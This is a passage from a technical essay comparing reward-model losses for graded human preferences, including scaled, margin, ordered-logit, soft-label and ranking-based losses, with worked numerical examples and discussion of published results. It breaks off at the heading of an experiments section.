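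*Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (Zadrozny, Langford and Abe, 2003) showed that weighting each example by its own cost turns minimising total cost into minimising ordinary errors on a different distribution of examples. The scaled loss weights examples in this way if preference strength is the cost of getting a pair wrong.

Elkan advised training on the data as given and applying the costs only when making decisions. Prati and Johari (2026) still follow this principle in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that its main advantage appears when the costs change. Calibrated probabilities then require only a new threshold, whereas with poorly calibrated ones someone has to search for the best threshold each time. For reward models, the equivalent would be to learn how many people prefer a response separately from how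 strongly they prefer it, then decide how to combine the two.

Elkan also argued that rebalancing the data has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, found that class weighting had a large effect on the scores of neural networks. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labeled as showing it. They weighted positive cases by β and negative cases by 1 − β, with β set to 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. For each setting, they scored every image by averaging the scores from 80 networks that had not trained on it.

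When both classes had a weight of 0.5, the scores matched the observed rates of pneumonia. At 0.9 they were too high, and at 0.99 they were much too high. The formula predicts by how much. A β of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99, so an X-ray with a 1% chance of showing pneumonia should get a score of 50%. The measured curves lay close to the predicted ones at all three settings. If a is the network's score, solving the formula for the true probability gives the correction

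$$p = \frac{(1-\beta)\,a}{\beta + (1-2\beta)\,a}$$

which turns that 50% back into 1%. After this correction, the scores at 0.9 and 0.99 were also close to calibrated.

This is good evidence that the outputs of real networks can roughly match the algebraic result, but it comes from a favourable setting. Caplin and colleagues think that averaging so many networks probably explains why the corrected scores were calibrated, since single deep networks are often overconfident. They also leave open whether class weights affect what a network learns, as well as how its scores express what it has learned.

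### Why preference data have no single correction

Computing one weight ratio and dividing it out works for X-rays because "positive" means pneumonia in every image and the weight ratio is always β/(1−β). Reward models would need a similarly constant ratio to be repaired the same way.

In preference data, which response is labeled A is arbitrary. If the order is random, A wins half of the comparisons, and votes for A have the same average weight as votes for B across the dataset. The overall correction is therefore log 1, or zero. But log(w_A/w_B) may be 0.9 or −1.1 for a single pair, and swapping the two responses reverses its sign, so the errors in individual pairs cancel only when averaged over the dataset.

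Class weights in ordinary logistic regression mostly change the intercept, which is easy to adjust afterwards. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no intercept, so the shift for each pair has to change the rewards.

Elkan's theorems also require that rebalancing leave the mix of examples within each class unchanged. Weighting by grade changes that mix, making clear wins more common and narrow wins rarer both among the comparisons that A wins and among those that B wins.

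A valid correction would need the average strength on each side of every pair, but a reward model outputs only the difference between two scores. The training data may not contain this information either. In the filtered HelpSteer2 data, for example, no pair has votes on both sides.

### Which weights keep a loss proper

In the theory of scoring rules, whether a weighted loss stays proper depends on what determines the weights. By the earlier proof, the loss stays proper if the weights depend only on the input (here the prompt and its two responses).

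A weight may also depend on the model's own prediction. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that every smooth proper loss for two outcomes contains such a weight. Write q for the predicted probability and R for the expected loss. Then

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial q} = (q-p)\,\omega(q)$$

where ω(q) is never negative. The factor q − p puts the minimum at the true probability, and ω determines which predictions the loss is most sensitive to. For squared error ω is constant. For log loss it is 1/(q(1−q)), which is 4 at a prediction of 50% and 101 at 99%. A developer could replace this with a function that emphasises close calls, and a model able to fit every pair would still learn the right probabilities.

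To preserve the probabilities, the weight has to multiply the gradient of the loss, and it has to be the same whichever response wins. Multiplying the loss itself by a function of q generally moves the minimum, because the model can then lower its loss by moving to predictions with smaller weights. The second condition rules out some natural ways of concentrating on hard examples, such as multiplying each vote's gradient by the probability the model gave to the losing response. That weight depends on which response won as well as on q, so for the 80–20 pair the gradients balance at a prediction of 67% instead of 80%.

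Buja and colleagues also discuss the exponential loss used in boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers into a strong one. This loss is always minimised when the score is half the log-odds. For our pair that score is 0.693, which the logistic function converts to 67%. Doubling the score before applying the function recovers 80%. A reward difference can therefore be converted to a probability even if it doesn't equal the log-odds, as long as the same known function relates the two for every pair.

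A weight that depends on the outcome makes the loss improper. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) examines forecasts of quantities such as inflation, where people may care most about extreme values. It shows that when a proper score is multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying their true probabilities by the weights and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With two outcomes, this is the formula for σ(Δ*). Preference strength is such a weight whenever people who prefer A and people who prefer B differ in how strongly they feel about the same pair.

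Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) write in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that when the public judges forecasters only after a disaster, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They simulated 10,000 observations and compared the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately too high by 2.5 standard deviations. Across all observations, the best forecast had an average absolute error of 0.64, compared with 2.51 for the exaggerated one. Among the highest 5% of observations, the exaggerated forecast looked better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

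Judging only extreme cases is like giving them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 have the same kind of effect, but a much milder one. If supporters of A are more likely to feel strongly, the model can lower its loss by overestimating how many supporters A has.

Forecasters can emphasise some outcomes and still use a proper score. The censored likelihood score does this by adding a term for the total probability that a forecast placed outside the region of interest. In the same simulation, with all the emphasis on the highest 5% of outcomes, the best forecast scored 0.164 and the exaggerated one 2.205, where lower is better. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* extends this idea to a wider family of scores. Researchers disagree about how useful such scores are. Lerch and colleagues found that the plain log score was often at least as good as weighted scores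 at distinguishing between forecasts, while *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that weighted scores help when a forecast only has to be good in one region.

This remedy cannot preserve the emphasis in a plain choice between A and B. If we scale the larger of the two weights to 1, the extra term cancels the weighting and leaves the ordinary log loss plus a constant. Adding emphasis while keeping the loss proper requires more than two outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan's method does not weight the outcomes but the thresholds at which it checks a forecast. For graded preferences, a model could predict the chance that a vote falls beyond each boundary between grades, and its loss could weight some boundaries more than others. The model would then have to predict grades as well as winners.

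### When the distortion is nearly a change of units

How much this matters depends on how annotators use the grades. Suppose each annotator has an inner preference for A over B, equal to the true log-odds s plus random logistic noise. The annotator picks A if this preference is positive, and grades A "slightly better" up to 1, "better" from 1 to 2, and "much better" above 2. The grades for B mirror these. This is an ordered logit with cut points at 0, ±1 and ±2. Afsharrad and colleagues use a model of this type but learn the cut points from data.

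With weights of 1, 2 and 3, every vote for A adds one unit of weight, plus another if the inner preference exceeds 1 and a third if it exceeds 2. The scaled loss is therefore lowest at

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{\sigma(s)+\sigma(s-1)+\sigma(s-2)}{\sigma(-s)+\sigma(-s-1)+\sigma(-s-2)}$$

| Share who prefer A | True log-odds | Average weight, A | Average weight, B | Log-odds after weighting | Apparent share |
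|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 1.87 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 2.18 | 1.58 | 1.71 | 85% |
| 95.3% | 3 | 2.69 | 1.52 | 3.57 | 97.3% |

The weights depend on the label, since the majority feels more strongly in every row, but the result is close to multiplying all the log-odds by 1.2. Dividing the weighted log-odds by 1.2 gives probabilities of 60.3%, 80.6% and 95.1%, all within a percentage point of the true values. The ranking never changes. Weights of 1, 3 and 10 multiply the same three log-odds by 1.47, 1.45 and 1.37, so dividing by a single number would correct most of that error too.

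The stretch is not perfectly uniform. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the shift in log-odds can't exceed about 0.69 under this model, so the stretch factor falls to 1.13 at a true log-odds of 5. The weighted values also don't add up exactly. If A beats B and B beats C at 4 to 1 each, the two differences sum to 3.41, but the best value for A against C is 3.32. These errors hardly matter next to the noise in preference data. If annotators behaved like this, developers could weight by strength and little would change except the unit of reward.

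### When no reward fits

The nearly uniform stretch depends on all annotators using the same cut points for every kind of pair. If some annotators tend to use stronger labels than others, they get more influence. Suppose there are two equally large groups of annotators. In the first, 90% prefer A and everyone always says "much better". In the second, 40% prefer A and everyone always says "slightly better". The true share who prefer A is 65%, but the scaled loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 77.5%.

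Uneven grading can also produce targets that no reward model could match. Suppose three responses to a prompt differ mainly in length. The long one gets 60% of votes against the medium one, the medium one gets 60% against the short one, and the long one gets 69% against the short one, as Bradley–Terry implies. In the first two comparisons the lengths are similar, so voters call whichever response they prefer slightly better. Between the long and short responses, voters who like detail still call the long one slightly better, but those who like brevity call the short one much better.

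| Comparison | True log-odds | Shift from weighting | Log-odds after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Medium over short | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Long over short | 0.811 | −1.099 | −0.288 |

The ordinary loss has a perfect solution here, with scores of 0.811, 0.405 and 0. After weighting, the best values for the three pairs put long above medium, medium above short and short above long, which no set of scores can do. The long-medium and medium-short differences must add up to the long-short difference, but they add up to 0.811 and the long-short difference is −0.288.

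If each comparison is equally common, the scaled loss is lowest when all three responses have almost the same score. The model then predicts about 50% for each pair, even though the true majorities are 60%, 60% and 69%. A different mix of comparisons would produce a different compromise. We therefore can't recover the true shares by applying the formula in reverse, even if we know the average weights for every pair, because the model never predicts the values that the formula gives.

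Most training sets contain only one comparison per prompt, so the conflict wouldn't show up within a single prompt, but it can still arise between similar prompts because the network uses the same parameters for all of them.

In other cases the shifts add up, and a reward model can fit them without visible error. Suppose annotators say "much better" whenever the winner contains working code, and "slightly better" otherwise. The weight then depends only on the winner, and a reward model can reach the minimum by adding log 3 to the score of every response with working code. If people are evenly split between a response with working code and one without, the model will predict 75% for the one with code. Checking the scores for contradictions would not reveal the problem, because they are all consistent.

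### The margin loss

The margin loss moves the minimum even when both sides feel equally strongly. Suppose every comparison has the same margin m. Votes for A contribute −log σ(Δ − m) and votes for B contribute −log σ(−Δ − m), so the expected loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta-m) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1+e^(Δ−m)) = (1−p)/(1+e^(−Δ−m)), or

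$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1+e^{\Delta-m}}{1+e^{-\Delta-m}}$$

When m is 0, the right-hand side simplifies to e^Δ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. With a positive margin, the reward difference overstates every majority:

| Share who prefer A | Apparent share, m = 1 | Apparent share, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67.5% | 91.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

The gradients explain the size of the effect. With a margin of 3 and the difference at its correct value of 1.386, each vote for A pushes the difference up with a strength of 0.83, and each vote for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.99. The difference grows because there are four times as many votes for A. It stops growing at 4.10, where A's lead exceeds the margin and each vote for A pushes with a strength of only 0.25.

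Dividing the log-odds by a constant would not correct this, because the inflation depends on the size of the majority. With a margin of 3, the log-odds grow by a factor of 5.7 for a 60% majority and 2 for a 95% majority. But if the margin is constant and known, the equation above gives p exactly. For example, m = 3 and Δ = 4.10 give p = 0.80.

This works for any pair whose difference the model can set freely, but the best differences again don't add up across responses. If A beats B and B beats C at 4 to 1 each, the best difference with a margin of 3 is 4.10 for both pairs. These sum to 8.20, but the best difference for A against C is only 5.71. A model trained with a constant margin may therefore be unable to reach the best difference for every pair, even when Bradley–Terry describes the annotators perfectly.

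In practice, margins depend on the grade, so the reward difference alone no longer determines p. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, the same 80–20 split gives a difference of 2.15 if everyone says "slightly better" and 4.10 if everyone says "much better". Recovering the share requires knowing how often each side uses each grade. Under the ordered logit described earlier, the margin loss turns 80% into 97%, while the scaled loss turns it into 85%.

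The two losses also give very different probabilities when a minority has a strong preference. If 80 annotators find A slightly better and 20 find B much better, the scaled loss with weights of 1 and 3 is lowest when the model gives A a 57% chance of being preferred. The margin loss with margins of 1 and 3 is lowest at 89%, almost the same as if the 20 had also said "slightly better". When A is well ahead, the gradient from each vote for B is already close to its maximum, so a larger margin adds little. Margins of 1 to 3 can make the model favor the minority's choice only if the majority is below 57%, or below 66% if the weakest grade has a margin of zero, as in one version that Meta tried for Llama 2.

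## The case for modelling strength instead of weighting by it

The scaled and margin losses both use the grade to set how strongly a comparison pushes two rewards apart. The alternative is to treat the grade as data, since annotators produce a grade as well as a winner. A reward model can then be trained to predict the two together, with a likelihood that includes preference strength as well as the choice.

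Afsharrad and colleagues argued for modelling preference strength in March 2026. The Bradley–Terry model describes how a reward difference leads to a choice, but margins, weights and soft labels (discussed below) don't describe how it leads to a grade of preference strength. Developers therefore can't tell whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one, and they have to retune such numbers whenever the grading scale changes.

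### Predicting the grade

The ordered logit described earlier, in which cut points turn an annotator's inner preference into a grade, provides such an account, with s now standing for the reward difference. In the version that worked best for Afsharrad and colleagues, the cut points are ±c₁, ±c₂ and ±c₃, and anything between −c₁ and c₁ is a tie. Training learns the cut points along with the rewards. If k is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, the probability that an annotator gives A at least grade k is

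$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma(s - c_k)$$

Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each grade. With cut points at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, a reward difference of 1.386 produces these predictions:

| Grade | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 24.7% |
| A better | 22.4% |
| A slightly better | 23.7% |
| Tie | 16.0% |
| B slightly better | 7.9% |
| B better | 3.3% |
| B much better | 2.0% |

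The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded grade. This is log loss with seven outcomes instead of two, so it is strictly proper, and nobody has to choose a weight. Ties also become useful because they pull the reward difference toward zero, whereas the scaled loss would multiply their terms by zero.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an "all-threshold" loss. For each of the six cut points, it asks whether the grade lies above that point, applies the ordinary logistic loss to the answer, and adds up the six results. They present this as a method without a probability model. But if the ordered logit is correct, each term is a proper score for its own yes-or-no question, so the true rewards and cut points minimise the sum too. (The printed formula treats a tie and a slight preference for A as the same outcome, presumably a slip in the indexing.)

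### From grades back to a preference probability

In the table, A wins 70.8% of the time, B wins 13.2% and the rest are ties. Without the ties, A wins 84.3% of the time. Applying the plain logistic function to 1.386 gives 80%. Under this model, that is the share of people who would pick A if they had to choose and everyone in the tie zone followed their slight preference.

The odds that A wins a decided case are

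$$\frac{\sigma(s-c_1)}{\sigma(-s-c_1)} = \frac{1+e^{s+c_1}}{1+e^{-s+c_1}}$$

This is the equation for the minimum of the margin loss with a margin of −c₁. A developer who discarded the ties would therefore need a margin of −0.5 to recover s from the remaining votes. Meta tried only zero or positive margins for Llama 2.

Statisticians have used such models for decades. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes how Agresti applied the ordered logit to graded comparisons in 1992. When the only possible outcomes are a win, a tie and a loss, the ordered logit becomes a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Afsharrad and colleagues describe their framework as the first principled one for training reward models on graded preferences, not for modelling graded comparisons in general.

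One of Cattelan's examples applies the method to data from students in Vienna, who compared universities where they might spend a semester. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. A version of the method with normal noise puts London 0.432 ahead, with cut points at ±0.153. It predicts 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% with no preference, compared with actual shares of 61%, 30% and 9%. A simpler model that split each no-preference answer evenly between the two universities gave almost the same scores.

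A model can include ties and still keep the logistic reading of reward differences. Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that this keeps the odds of a win against a loss equal to the ratio of the strengths, which the Rao–Kupper model does not. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as "gated" because it treats whether there is a winner and which response wins as separate factors. Under this model, a reward difference of 1.386 means that A wins exactly 80% of decided cases. The meaning of a reward difference therefore depends on which tie model the developer chose, even though both models use every vote.

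### What sets the scale

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that their losses can have no minimum at finite rewards and cut points. Suppose every reward difference in the training set falls between the right cut points. Doubling all the rewards and cut points keeps each difference between the same cut points but moves it further from them, so the loss falls, approaching zero as the scale grows. Bradley–Terry has the same problem with a pair that has only one vote. Conflicting grades for the same pair would stop this growth, but HelpSteer2 has only one combined grade per pair.

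The researchers added a penalty on the squared cut points, multiplied by a coefficient λ. Without it, the cut points kept growing throughout training. With λ at 0.1 or 1, the cut points stabilised, and so did the rewards, since the two have to match. At 0.1 the cut points still jumped suddenly, and the researchers excluded models saved during those jumps because their rewards were unreliable.

The penalty can also distort the probabilities, because it favours cut points closer together than those that best fit the data. For the pair in the table, suppose it halves c₁ from 0.5 to 0.25. If we fit only wins, ties and losses, the best reward difference falls to 1.23, and the model predicts 72.6% wins for A, 8.8% ties and 18.6% wins for B. A's share of decided cases drops from 84.3% to 79.6%. The researchers picked λ between 0.1 and 5 depending on the model and dataset, and chose among saved models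 by ranking accuracy, without checking the probabilities in either case.

### How well it ranks responses and predicts grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then tested them on RM-Bench and RewardBench. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. The last column shows how often each loss came first across all 12 comparisons.

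| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Times best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Scaled | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit does best on average, but gaps of two or three points between losses could easily be due to chance. Each result comes from a single random seed. The asymmetric version differs only in learning the cut points for A and B separately, which adds three parameters to a model with billions, yet it averages 3.5 points lower. In a separate test, the researchers shifted some of the training grades up or down by one level. The RewardBench score was 84.3 with no grades shifted, 80.8 with 75% shifted, and 84.6 with all of them shifted.

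They also asked whether developers could train a reward model in the usual way and add the cut points later. They froze models trained with the scaled, margin and soft-label losses, fitted cut points to the models' reward differences on the training data, and predicted grades for 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs.

| Loss | Within one grade, training | Within one grade, test | Exactly right, test | Average error in grades, test |
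|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, cut points added later | 69.3% | 37.1% | 10.9% | 2.67 |
| Margin, cut points added later | 77.8% | 48.7% | 16.1% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, cut points added later | 51.6% | 47.8% | 12.9% | 1.73 |
| Ordered logit, trained jointly | 95.7% | 72.5% | 29.7% | 1.06 |

They conclude that fitting cut points afterwards can't recover the information in the grades, but that is probably too strong. The training and test sets add up to 9,125 pairs, which matches the size of HelpSteer2 before Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% that averaged to a tie. If 22% of the test pairs are ties, always predicting a tie would give the exact grade more often than any of the three models with added cut points. Such a poor result suggests that the cut points themselves were wrong. The researchers fitted them on the models' training pairs, where reward differences tend to be larger than on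 new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would be a fairer test. Joint training clearly predicts grades better than this procedure, and on HelpSteer3 it came within one grade for about 85% of validation pairs.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the usual target of 1 for the winner with a smaller number that depends on the grade. If t is the target for A, the loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -\,t\,\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-t)\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

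Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this approach to Apple's 2024 report on its language models and give targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example. Apple used a similar preference loss for its next generation of models, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). One advantage is that a single vote no longer pushes the reward difference towards infinity. For example, a difference of 1.10 best fits a target of 0.75.

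The loss is linear in the target t, so its expected value is lowest when σ(Δ) equals the average target for the pair. The prediction is therefore a true preference probability only if that average equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Fixed targets usually don't meet this condition. Suppose 80 annotators prefer A and 20 prefer B, all slightly, and a slight preference sets the target for the preferred response at 0.75. The average target for A is then 0.65, although the share who prefer A is 0.8. If everyone feels strongly and the targets are 0.95, the average is 0.77. If all 100 agree that A is slightly better, the model learns a probability of 0.75 instead of 1.

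Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, make this condition their only assumption about the grades. They compare it to a contest to guess the weight of an ox, reported in 1907, in which the average of 787 guesses was off by one pound. To make the assumption plausible, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. The grade then estimates the share of people who prefer the response, which is the probability a developer wants, but it no longer records how strongly the annotator feels. Annotators' errors also may not cancel out as they did in the contest, because someone who likes a response may overestimate how many others do.

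If the condition holds, finer grades carry less noise than single votes. Liu and colleagues tested this by using a 27-billion-parameter reward model in place of the population and generating labels whose average matched its probabilities. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% on RewardBench after training on plain choices, 80.2% with ties added, 81.0% with five grades and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. These results show that finer grades help when they meet the condition, but not that human grades meet it.

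In a second experiment, making 25% of the training pairs ties with a target of 0.5 had a larger effect on the probabilities. A 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 93.6% to 94.7%, but its log loss against the larger model's probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60. Always answering 50% would give a log loss of 0.69, so the model trained without ties ranked responses well but gave probabilities much worse than a constant 50%.

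Liu and colleagues reject the Rao–Kupper model for reward training because it needs an extra parameter for ties and more for finer grades, and because the later steps of RLHF never use the probability of a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues learn those parameters from the data instead of tuning them. The two groups still disagree about what should define a grade. Liu and colleagues want to define it in the annotators' instructions, which makes the probability easy to interpret but relies on annotators following those instructions.

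### Ranking comparisons by strength

In ResponseRank (December 2025), Kaufmann and colleagues assume only that a strength signal tends to rank stronger preferences above weaker ones within a group of similar comparisons. The signal can be a grade, the level of agreement between annotators, or response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is clear. A group might contain only one annotator's comparisons, so that the method never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's.

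The method sorts each group from strongest to weakest and adds an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the end. The score of each comparison is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Training then maximises the probability of this order under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by picking items one at a time from the top. For two comparisons with reward differences Δ₁ (the stronger) and Δ₂, that probability is

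$$P = \frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

where each 1 comes from the anchor. A group with a single comparison has only the last factor, which is σ(Δ), so the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. Developers can therefore mix in comparisons that have no strength signal.

With larger groups, ResponseRank's rewards generally differ from those learned with the Bradley–Terry loss, so its reward differences aren't necessarily log-odds. Suppose two reward differences are currently 1.386 and 0.405. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes them upward with strengths of 0.2 and 0.4, while ResponseRank pushes them with strengths of 0.38 and 0.17. The stronger preference gets almost twice its Bradley–Terry push and the weaker one less than half, much as they would under the scaled loss.

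Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson distance correlation to measure whether a model has learned preference strength. They draw random pairs of items and correlate the size of the true utility difference with the size of the predicted reward difference, ignoring which item ranks higher. They designed the measure to be unaffected by the scale of the rewards, as accuracy is, so a high value is not evidence of calibration. Computing it exactly requires the true utilities, which real preference data don't provide.

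In simulations, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry. Each dataset had just 50 training comparisons, with response times as the strength signal. When both choices and times were random, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.68 and accuracy from 76.9% to 80.8%. Shuffling the response times lowered the correlation to 0.26, which shows that a misleading strength signal is harmful.

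The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset of language-model responses with four annotations per pair. Ranking comparisons by how much the annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points and matched Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking them by stated strength, within each annotator, raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement roughly measures the share of annotators who prefer A, so the signal that helped most was information about the probability that Bradley–Terry is already designed to estimate.

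### A distribution for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, replaces each response's single score with a probability distribution over whole-number ratings. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from B's. For example, if B always gets a 5 and A gets a 9 with probability 0.8 and a 1 otherwise, A wins 80% of the time. A tie is a win for neither response, so two identical responses each have less than a 50% chance of beating the other.

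Training minimises the negative log of the winner's probability. For our 80–20 pair, this loss is lowest on average when the two win probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and equal ratings never occur, so the method can learn the right probability in principle. Optional labels of good, normal or bad push a response's ratings toward the matching part of the scale. Adding these labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the labels improve the probabilities.

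### When annotators don't fit the model

With one reward difference per pair, Bradley–Terry can exactly match the share of annotators who prefer A in a single pair. An ordered logit with seven grades also has one reward difference per pair, but it must fit the frequencies of all seven grades using cut points shared by every pair. If annotators don't grade as the model assumes, fitting the grades may make its estimate of the share who prefer A less accurate.

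Putting strength into the likelihood does not by itself keep the probabilities accurate. In the earlier case, 80 annotators find A slightly better and 20 find B much better. With cut points fixed at 0, ±1 and ±2, the ordered logit fits best at a reward difference of 0.02, so it predicts that 51% prefer A. The scaled loss gave 57% and the margin loss 89%. In the other case, half the annotators always said "much better" and the other half always said "slightly better". The true share was 65%, and the ordered logit predicts 77%, almost the same as the scaled loss.

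Modelling strength does make the problem easier to detect. In the first case, the ordered logit predicts that 23% of annotators will call A slightly better, but 80% do. A developer with several grades per pair could compare the predicted and observed frequencies and see that the model was wrong. The scaled loss doesn't predict grades, so it can't be checked this way.

Annotators use scales differently. Cattelan cites work on taste tests and cigarette brands in which people may use only some of the available grades, and describes models whose cut points vary by person or by the items compared. HelpSteer3 would be a natural place to try such models because its two vendors' annotators graded very differently, but Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set of cut points for everyone. They claim robustness to annotators who misjudge strength, based on the test that shifted grades by one level. But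 a shift of one level can't turn a win for A into a win for B, and each grade was equally likely to move up or down, so the test doesn't cover annotators who always exaggerate.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose asking which of two preferences is stronger instead of grading each one. The reward difference for the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger. Their experiments derived these answers from AI-generated scores. The version that predicted winners most accurately was not the one whose reward differences best tracked preference strength, as measured by their correlation with the scores.

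The choice between logistic and normal noise matters here, as it does for Bradley–Terry, because the same grades can imply different choice probabilities under the two. Checking whether predicted grades are within one level of the annotator's is too coarse a test to settle which to use, because a prediction of "tie" passes whether the annotator slightly preferred A or slightly preferred B.

Afsharrad and colleagues compare errors on RewardBench, which is the closest they come to a calibration test. Their plain Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.83 units of reward, while the symmetric ordered logit ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.50. Read as log-odds, these averages correspond to 98% and 62% confidence in the wrong response. The paper describes this result as better calibration, but the penalty on the cut points also shrinks the rewards, and halving every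 reward would halve the average error without changing any ranking. A model that was unsure about every pair would make small errors too, so judging calibration also requires the reward differences on the pairs that the model ranked correctly.

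## The case that only the ranking matters

Many systems that use a reward model depend only on the order of its scores, as when a developer samples ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In November 2024, Sun and colleagues argued more generally that a reward model exists to help pick good responses, so it has to rank them correctly but doesn't have to predict how many people prefer each one. They compare reward models to neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though their confidence is often too high. If they are right, a loss that multiplies every log-odds by 1.2, or even by 3, does no harm.

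### Order consistency

A learned reward r̂ is order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward r:

$$(\hat r_A - \hat r_B)(r_A - r_B) > 0$$

This means that r̂ = h(r) for some strictly increasing function h. Sun and colleagues also apply the condition to responses to different prompts, which is more than a developer needs to choose among answers to one prompt.

Nobody observes the true reward, so their theorem starts from agreement with annotators. It assumes that annotators are right more often when the gap between two responses is larger. If the model matches almost every label and the annotators are almost always right, most of the model's rankings are correct. For example, if annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair and the model matches 99.75% of their labels, the theorem guarantees that the model ranks at least 75% of pairs correctly.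 Adding the two error rates gives a better guarantee of at least 97%, because the model can only be wrong where it disagrees with the annotator or the annotator is wrong. Neither result helps much with our 80–20 pair, where no model can match more than 80% of the labels.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extend the argument to noisy labels. They assume only that the majority prefers the response with the higher true reward. For a single pair, many losses are then lowest when the majority's choice has the higher score. Some of these, including the logistic and squared losses, also recover the probability, while others, such as the hinge and sigmoid losses, recover only the order.

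The sigmoid loss is 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward difference. For the 80–20 pair, its expected value is 0.8 − 0.6σ(Δ), which keeps falling as Δ grows. The same happens with a 95–5 pair, so the size of Δ no longer distinguishes the two pairs. But the sigmoid loss is less sensitive to random labelling errors. The losses for the two possible labels always add up to 1, so flipping a random fraction ε of the labels multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant. This doesn't change which reward function has the lowest expected loss.

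Nishimori and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit tends to win. With clean labels, the sigmoid loss ranked 91.2% of test pairs correctly and the logistic loss 89.8%. With 40% of the labels flipped, they ranked 68.8% and 58.3% correctly. Giving up the probability can therefore improve the ranking, at least when labels are very noisy.

### Classifiers in place of Bradley–Terry

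If only the order matters, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, labelling the winner 1 and the loser 0. They train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a prompt and a single response, and use its log-odds as the reward. The classifier isn't given the opposing response, so it estimates the chance of winning against a random opponent.

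They prove that, under Bradley–Terry, this score is at least the true reward minus a constant. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses classifier scores to guide a search through a language model's reasoning, proves the same bound and concludes that the order is preserved. The bound alone doesn't show this, because one response could exceed its bound by more than another. But the order is preserved if all responses to the prompt face the same mix of opponents, because a response with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent and so a higher overall win rate.

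The classifier's scores do not preserve the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Suppose half of the responses have a reward of 2 and the other half have a reward of −2. A response from the better half wins 50% of the time against others in that half and 98.2% of the time against the worse half, or 74.1% overall. The classifier's log-odds are then 1.05 for the better half and −1.05 for the worse half. Treating the difference of 2.10 as Bradley–Terry log-odds gives a better response an 89% chance of beating a worse one, instead of 98.2%.

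### The experiments

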